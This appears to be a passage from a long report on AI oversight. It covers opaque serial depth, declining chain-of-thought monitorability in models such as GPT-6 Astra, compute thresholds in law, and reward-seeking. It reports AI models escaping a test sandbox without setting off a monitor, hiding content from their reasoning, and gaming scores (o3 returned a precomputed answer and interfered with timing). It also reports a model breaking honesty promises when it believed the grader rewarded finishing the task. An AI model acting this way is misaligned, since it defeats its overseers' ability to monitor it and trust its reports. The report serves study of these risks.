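To tell whether a new architecture breaks the condition, researchers have to measure how much reasoning it allows between written tokens. The number of layers is a poor measure because engineers don't agree on what counts as one layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows a better, four-step measure from the theory of computation.

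1. Write the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each one either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number.
2. Find the longest path from input to output and count the operations on it. Operations that can run side by side count only once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four pairs become two pairs and then one.
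3. Take the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so that the result doesn't depend on how a programmer arranged the work. The circuit may not be enormously larger than the network. Otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any network look shallow.
4. Mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation from one readable point to the next.

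In symbols, the depth of a function f is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

where C ranges over circuits that compute f and whose size is at most a polynomial in the number of parameters. The opaque serial depth is the largest value of Depth(fᵘ) over all readable points u, where fᵘ computes u from the readable points before it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces negative totals with zero.

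| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight (1), replace negatives (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products (2), replace negatives (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four products (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Now suppose the network feeds its output back in as a new input and runs again. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read the number passed between the two runs, but 18 if they can't. A chain of thought is like the first case, and a loop inside the network is like the second.

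Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network in practice, but any circuit that performs the same computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Fixed part | Added each time the text doubles in length | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 | 8 | 4,490 |
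| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 | 10 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 | 16 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 | 20 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound on opaque depth is only 2.6 times as high. Longer texts also raise the bound only slightly, because a transformer adds up information from all earlier tokens at once, and doubling the number of tokens adds only one round to each sum. Making ordinary transformers bigger therefore increases their opaque depth slowly.

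A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so its longest opaque path can run through the whole text. At 131,072 tokens, that path includes 131,072 steps from token to token, while each of a transformer's sums over the same text takes 17 rounds. Depth can grow further in models that feed their final internal state back to the first layer in place of a token, because the path then goes through every layer again at each step.

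A looped transformer is a milder case, because its depth grows with the number of times it repeats its layers but not with the length of the text. A model that ran a third of its layers four times would be about twice as deep as the same model without loops.

The measure has two weaknesses. A high figure shows that a network has room for long unwritten reasoning, but the network may not have learned to use it. The result also depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had no exact definition. They suggested checking whether people can use what appears at a given point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what developers trained that point to do.

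In November 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the second suggestion into a rule that anyone can apply before training starts (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). For a point to count as readable under this rule, pretraining must have taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The output must consist only of tokens that got their meaning in this way, and nobody may have altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Training signals also must not flow backwards through the point, since they could gradually turn its contents into a private code.

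A developer can calculate this version from the planned architecture, training recipe and manner of use, before spending money on the model. But the calculation leaves out ordinary later training, so a model's depth by this rule wouldn't change even if reinforcement learning turned its reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend publishing the figure alongside direct tests of monitorability. They found that among models with published weights, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

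### The first measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 direct evaluations of monitorability, with 24 test environments. In some, the testers change something, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems that only a few methods can solve and ask the monitor which method the model used. The rest ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

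The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, calls this score g-mean². It is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly well. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitoring still had gaps, and monitors did very badly at detecting one kind of flattery.

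OpenAI also looked at two of the threats. It tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early and never fell meaningfully. Two runs are little evidence, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might turn out differently. It then trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Developers could therefore improve monitorability by running a smaller model for longer, which takes extra computation that OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern.

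In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but limited the claim to "today". It was also studying whether models could deliberately control what they write.

### A model that writes everything at once

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, June 2026) tested the assumption on a Google model that doesn't write one token after another. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which they can't read directly. Each list is a weighted average of the internal codes for the candidate tokens, so it can represent several of them at once.

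If those lists are unreadable, all 48 rounds form a single opaque stretch, and the bound on depth is 608,016. That is 28.6 times the bound of 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which Google based DiffusionGemma. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which cuts its bound to about a third. If the lists are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The absolute numbers are rough. The same program gives a larger Gemma 4 model a bound of only 13,750, so the ratio between two closely related models is more informative than either bound alone.

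Engels and colleagues then tested whether the lists were readable. They kept only the eight most likely tokens in each list, or only those with a probability above 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 real user prompts, most of the tokens that passed the 3% cut-off were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4.

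This is good evidence that a new architecture doesn't necessarily make a model unreadable. But it applies to only one model, and Engels and colleagues attribute the result partly to a design choice that keeps the lists close to the codes for real words. They warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, might produce lists nobody can interpret. Even people who can read every snapshot may not understand how the model got from one to the next, because any word in the block can change in any round.

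DiffusionGemma also shows how much the figure depends on the definition of "readable". Sheffield and colleagues' rule excludes blends of several tokens, so the higher figure probably applies under that rule, but Engels and colleagues' experiments support the lower one. Sheffield and colleagues' rule is applied before training, so it has to be cautious even about designs that later turn out to be harmless.

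### Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. That would make Astra a looped transformer. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an account of the reaction, Hashim (2026) explains that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

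OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the same post.

If the reply is accurate, it rules out a model that carries unreadable states through a whole text, and the ratio is far below the worst-case figure for DiffusionGemma. It still allows moderate looping, like the example above in which a third of the layers run four times. But Pachocki didn't explain how he counted, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so nobody outside the company can check the ratio. Depth also only limits how much a model could do without writing, and the model may do less than that.

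OpenAI published its own tests of that on 3 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The main finding, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, was a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such results in system cards, and OpenAI did so although they were unflattering. Korbak and colleagues had also suggested that developers use system cards to document any decision to adopt an architecture without monitorable reasoning. The Astra card's section on data and training doesn't mention the architecture.

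Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its chains of thought were also much shorter, and more of them were very short or empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap disappeared for longer ones, but it remained in two environments, one involving health questions and the other destructive actions. OpenAI concluded that Astra seemed to have both less tendency to write out its reasoning and less need to.

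Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, though OpenAI cautioned that some of this improvement came from quirks of the tests. Monitors given both reasoning and actions generally did worse.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. AISI ran its own version of this test and measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. It measured difficulty by how long the problem would take a strong student in mathematics competitions.

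| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of problems solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, 750 to 1,250 tokens long (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |

AISI could generally still understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. AISI had little time, couldn't complete tests of Astra as an agent, and noted that some of the mathematics problems might have been in Astra's training data. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

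The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes can be consistent with Pachocki's factor of two, because a problem that takes a student eight times as long doesn't necessarily take a network eight times as many consecutive steps. The network may use a shortcut or do more of the work in parallel. A model can also learn to use its existing depth much better. So although depth is useful for checking an architecture, it is a poor guide to what a trained model can do without writing out its reasoning.

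The 2025 reassurance assumed a standard transformer, so by the standards applied to earlier claims, it is void for Astra if the reports about Astra's architecture are right. That meant someone had to test again whether Astra's reasoning was readable, not that it was unreadable. The new tests show that the property has weakened but not disappeared. Astra's depth is still limited, so it must write when its reasoning is long enough, and people can mostly follow what it writes. But it can do much more reasoning before it has to write anything, and it has more control over what it writes.

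### What architecture, scale and training each contributed

Comparing Astra with Sol can't show which change caused the decline, because OpenAI changed the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning and, reportedly, the architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, studied the causes separately. Its authors include Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, who had both signed the 2025 paper. It uses two indirect measures, how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes. It calls both imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

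They found that some architectural changes do improve unwritten reasoning, which supports the 2025 warning. DiffusionGemma is the counterexample, since a drastic change of design left its monitorability about the same. The effect on monitorability seems to depend on whether the new design lets a model do useful work in states that people can't interpret, and developers have to test for that case by case.

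Scale affects how much of a model's reasoning is readable, even if the architecture stays the same. The November study found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls, that is, as it gets better at predicting text. Developers lower perplexity with every larger or better pretraining run. This agrees with OpenAI's 2025 finding that larger models are harder to monitor at equal capability. Korbak and colleagues didn't include ordinary pretraining scaling among their four threats, though they noted elsewhere that fewer tasks would require writing as models learned to reason internally. Someone who watched only for new architectures would therefore miss part of the decline in readable reasoning.

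Training mainly affects what a model writes in its reasoning and how well it can control that text. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. In 2025 OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. The two results are compatible because a model may gain the ability to control its reasoning without using that ability on ordinary tasks.

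Developers can also affect written reasoning by grading it directly, which Korbak and colleagues listed as a threat. If developers penalized a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning as well as for taking them, it might stop mentioning them without taking fewer. Anyone who read only the reasoning would then think the model had improved.

OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and concluded after investigating that this probably hadn't reduced their monitorability much. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. So brief exposure to such grading doesn't always make a model much harder to monitor. The damage probably depends on what the grading rewards and how often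 it is applied.

### How fast the property is weakening

AISI had forecast this trend. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities, and predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode unless someone intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecast against AISI's tests of new models in December. It found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The forecast was right about the direction but underestimated the pace for some properties, much as other forecasters had underestimated capabilities.

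凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model AISI had tested got beyond about six minutes. The September estimate was 30.9 minutes, so the exact number is uncertain, but the gap is large in both sets of results. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

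If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions. AISI tested this fallback by telling models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a model can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

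That percentage leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, whose developer AISI didn't name, scored 32% on the same measure, so the percentage hasn't risen steadily with newer models. Still, OpenAI's better scores for monitoring Astra's actions came from ordinary tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well monitoring would work on a model that is trying to avoid notice.

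According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend toward AI systems that are harder to monitor will reverse by itself. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters now because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will do what they are meant to do. In some recent incidents the agents didn't, and one of these happened while AISI was running tests.

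### How serious is the change?

The people who disagree about Astra largely agree on the theory. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project co-wrote the original warning in 2025. Kokotajlo responded with an expletive, and Greenblatt wrote that the reported architecture, if confirmed, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

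Part of their alarm is about precedent. Hashim reports that some researchers think no company should trade any monitorability for performance, because once one does, competitors will find it hard not to follow. On this view, a factor of two is a bad sign even if it does little harm, because there is no natural reason to stop there. Winter (2026) takes a similar position on legal grounds in the *Lawfare* article *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability.

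The 2025 paper was more flexible. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to weigh monitorability against other evidence of safety, and allowed that a small loss of monitorability might be justified by a large gain in alignment. OpenAI makes roughly this argument in defence of Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that monitorability had fallen and said the company took the trend seriously. But it also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It added that the worst monitoring results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection.

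This defence is weaker if the system that raised the flags relied partly on written reasoning, because a model that writes less would then get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI seems aware of this. Six days after the launch, it added a note to the system card saying that the absence of observed failures should be read alongside the limits of its monitoring. Fewer flags are some evidence of better behaviour, but they can't fully make up for a loss of monitorability while it is hard to tell which of the two caused the drop.

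OpenAI also argues that the risk may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, because it found no sign of Astra concealing complex reasoning inside unrelated text. AISI's sandbox tests fit this, since the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes OpenAI's claim about concealed reasoning and argues that the evidence doesn't justify confidence about what Astra can't do. Even if OpenAI is right, "little reasoning" covers much more than it did a few months earlier, when Sol could solve four-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, because Astra can solve half-hour ones.

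How much this matters depends on whether the most serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought many probably did, especially those requiring planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they left the question open. They also expected people to trust AI with more high-stakes work, where a single unplanned action might do great damage. The answer has practical consequences for OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

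Developers may be able to recover some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) reports that training models specifically to be monitorable works, whether or not their monitorability has declined. The researchers haven't established whether the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. Such training can make a model write out its reasoning more fully and clearly, but it can't restore the need to do so. If it succeeds, monitoring will depend more on propensity, which Korbak and colleagues considered the weaker of their two reasons.

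## Which assumptions about compute and training have weakened?

OpenAI and AISI tested Astra closely because people expected it to be one of the strongest models in the world. Lawmakers can't rely on reputation, so the European Union and California decide which models need scrutiny mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This works only if compute closely tracks capability. A second common assumption is that language models mainly imitate text and so are unlikely to pursue goals of their own. Both assumptions were safer when training consisted mostly of pretraining.

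### The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ lines

A rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore took about

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European line and below the Californian one.

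The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or its reach.

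California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, as well as pretraining. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Any capable model below the threshold therefore also leaves a gap in that evidence.

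Support for such lines came from research on scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and found that it fell smoothly as they used more compute C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. This pattern held over many orders of magnitude of compute. Since models with lower loss also tended to do better on other tasks, a regulator could estimate roughly how capable a model would be before its developer started training it.

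This relationship only ever applied to one training recipe. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. They used that compute better by giving Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters and training it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, against 60% for Gopher.

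### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a fixed line

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if training a model took 10²⁶ operations when the governor signed SB 53, a developer could match that model t years later with 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability |
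|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the compute requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years), slightly longer than the time from the signing to December 2026. By that December, a model that only just counted as a frontier model in 2025 would need little more compute than the European threshold. A developer who stayed just under 10²⁶ operations could build a model that would have taken almost 10²⁷ with 2025 methods. If efficiency only tripled each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten used to correct Cotra's forecast, the tenfold fall would take about 25 months.

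The later rows of the table are probably too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a design that activates only part of the network for each token saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer with a small budget wouldn't get the full sixfold gain, so a given capability comes within reach below a fixed compute threshold more slowly than the simple formula suggests.

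### Kaplan's statement

Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and in December 2026 they supplied some of the strongest evidence against the compute thresholds their research had helped to justify. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated this figure, and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capability.

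The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from McCandlish. So most of the year's Claude models would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, although some of them were among the best in the world. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶. In that case, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, but its duty to report on each new frontier model wouldn't cover its other models.

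Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had complained that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations was too low. He put leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He had objected in October that the bill, which Anthropic had drafted, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Sacks has a point about startups, because computing gets cheaper every year and more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations. But a threshold of 10²⁷ would have excluded most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The public debate was about where to set the threshold, and outsiders didn't know to within a factor of ten how much compute the leading models had used.

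The same problem is more serious for proposed international agreements. backslashN mentions Plan A, under which countries would monitor every large computing cluster and could then share algorithmic advances safely. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, a secret project can be smaller and harder to find. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so copying it would still take about 10²⁶. His numbers are guesses, but he is right that the most worrying Claude model can need a lot of compute to train even if most Claude models need little.

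### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed in November that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

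| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Capability rose less across three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 130 for 3.5 to 140 for 3.7, again at almost the same loss.

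These figures are direct evidence against a limit based on loss, which doesn't account for anything after pretraining. They are evidence against the EU and Californian thresholds only if reinforcement learning adds a lot of capability for little compute, because both laws include it in the total. It did for DeepSeek, which reported about 2.8 million hours of chip time for V3 and another 147,000 for turning it into the reasoning model R1, an increase of about 5%. The resulting gain on Epoch's index equaled roughly a year of progress at the earlier rate. By the rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so R1, which matched o1, was well below even the EU threshold.

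Reinforcement learning may not continue to use so little compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If other developers do the same, total training compute will grow, and a threshold that counts all of it will again cover some models that it now misses.

Computation during use is a bigger gap, because neither law counts it. On ARC-AGI, for example, o3 scored higher when it used more computation on each puzzle, with the same training compute. A user can also run many copies of a model side by side. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this weakens the case for training thresholds, since the risk from a model then depends partly on how much its users can spend. A regulator can't know how much that will be when training ends.

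### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as then designed were short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds that year in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it against chip purchases and electricity use, and a threshold spares almost all small developers. A capability test is more relevant, but it can't be run until the model is built, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute to choose which models get a closer look, and other evidence to determine what the developers of those models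 must do.

That defence is sound if the filter covers many models and regulators don't treat the ones it misses as safe. Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, thinks loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most, and roughly the same is true of compute. Although a very large training run by a competent developer is good evidence that the model is capable, a small run is no longer good evidence that it is weak. The EU law partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. SB 53 gives regulators no such power over individual models, though it requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027.

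Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws apply to companies instead of models, for instance to those that spend more than a set amount on AI research. Such a law would cover an efficient model from a large developer but miss one from a small company. California may also come to rely less on its compute threshold. The recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing through every stage of a model's development. Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

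Kaplan also objected that limiting pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. The same objection applies to any rule that burdens pretraining but not later training. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's view that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

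### Why a text predictor seemed unlikely to want anything

The best-known account of language models as imitators is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. It compares a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which determine how things move without favouring any outcome. The model can produce the words of a schemer or a saint, depending on the prompt, but these are characters it simulates, and their goals aren't the model's own.

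The argument rests on how pretraining works. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a token follows 70% of the time, the model gets its lowest average loss by giving it 70%. Steering events can't lower the loss further, because the document is already finished and a prediction can't change its next token. This training therefore rewards accuracy and doesn't reward preferring one future over another.

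Janus defined simulators as models trained to predict a body of data, whatever their architecture, and warned that a good enough simulator could simulate a dangerous agent. People who later wrote that chatbots can't have goals because they "only predict the next word" left out both the definition and the warning.

In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader case for reassurance, covering training on human feedback as well as pretraining, and put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more control over a network than parents or governments have over people, because developers can inspect and adjust every weight. They also argued that human values should be easy for a model to learn, because almost everything people write reflects them. If a model did start to plot in secret, they expected that gradient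 descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would tend to remove the plotting, because the parts of the network used for it could be helping with the task instead.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers breaks the central step in Janus's argument, because the model now writes the text that gets scored and can raise its score by steering where that text goes. As Belrose and Pope argue, hidden plotting that wastes effort should disappear, but training will strengthen an unwanted strategy that earns a higher score.

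### Models that cheat on tests

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of runs on a set of research engineering tasks. In one task, METR asked o3 to make a program faster. o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time.

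The cheating rate was only 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks, so the 30% on the first set isn't a general rate. METR thought the rates might differ because the model could see the scoring code in the first set. Newer models have continued to cheat, and in 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model using its standard agent set-up.

Cheating alone doesn't refute the imitation view. A model may have learned tricks that happened to work in training, without any notion of a score. People write about cheating, so a pure imitator would sometimes cheat. Evidence that a model keeps track of what its grader rewards and changes its behaviour to match would count against the view.

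### The experiment on o3

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, looked for that evidence with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards helping, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

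To change the model's beliefs, the researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same coding tasks. If the copies' code differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

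The researchers had to set two authorities against each other because, when early trials described only one authority's preference, models inferred that everyone else probably wanted the same thing. They also set ordinary users against the grader and included an invented European coding law as a control. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

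The main subjects were versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The preferences were mostly trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little when neither authority was the grader, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

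In one test, which used a preference that matters, the model promises to be honest and then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI's leadership always supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The difference in the rate of broken promises between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version. The researchers generally compare odds, because percentages near 0 or 100 can't change much in one direction. The odds of a broken promise were (0.40/0.60) / (0.24/0.76) ≈ 2 times as high under one belief as under the other for the early version, and (0.87/0.13) / (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68 times as high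 for the late version.

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. The researchers take this as some evidence that its honesty depended on what it thought training rewarded. They also suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which may have lowered the rate of broken promises in both columns. The comparison between columns is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

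This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. The evidence comes from one training run and from coding tasks, and OpenAI never released these versions of o3. Højmark and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in coding, where companies train hardest. They note that some models recognise the set-up as a test and side with users because they think that is what the testers want. A low score would then be hard to interpret.

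Two Anthropic models also showed signs of being aware of a grader during training. Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal activity associated with awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it lowered the model's score in training. These findings make it difficult to argue that models talk about graders only because they copied such talk from the internet.

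### Why such traits spread

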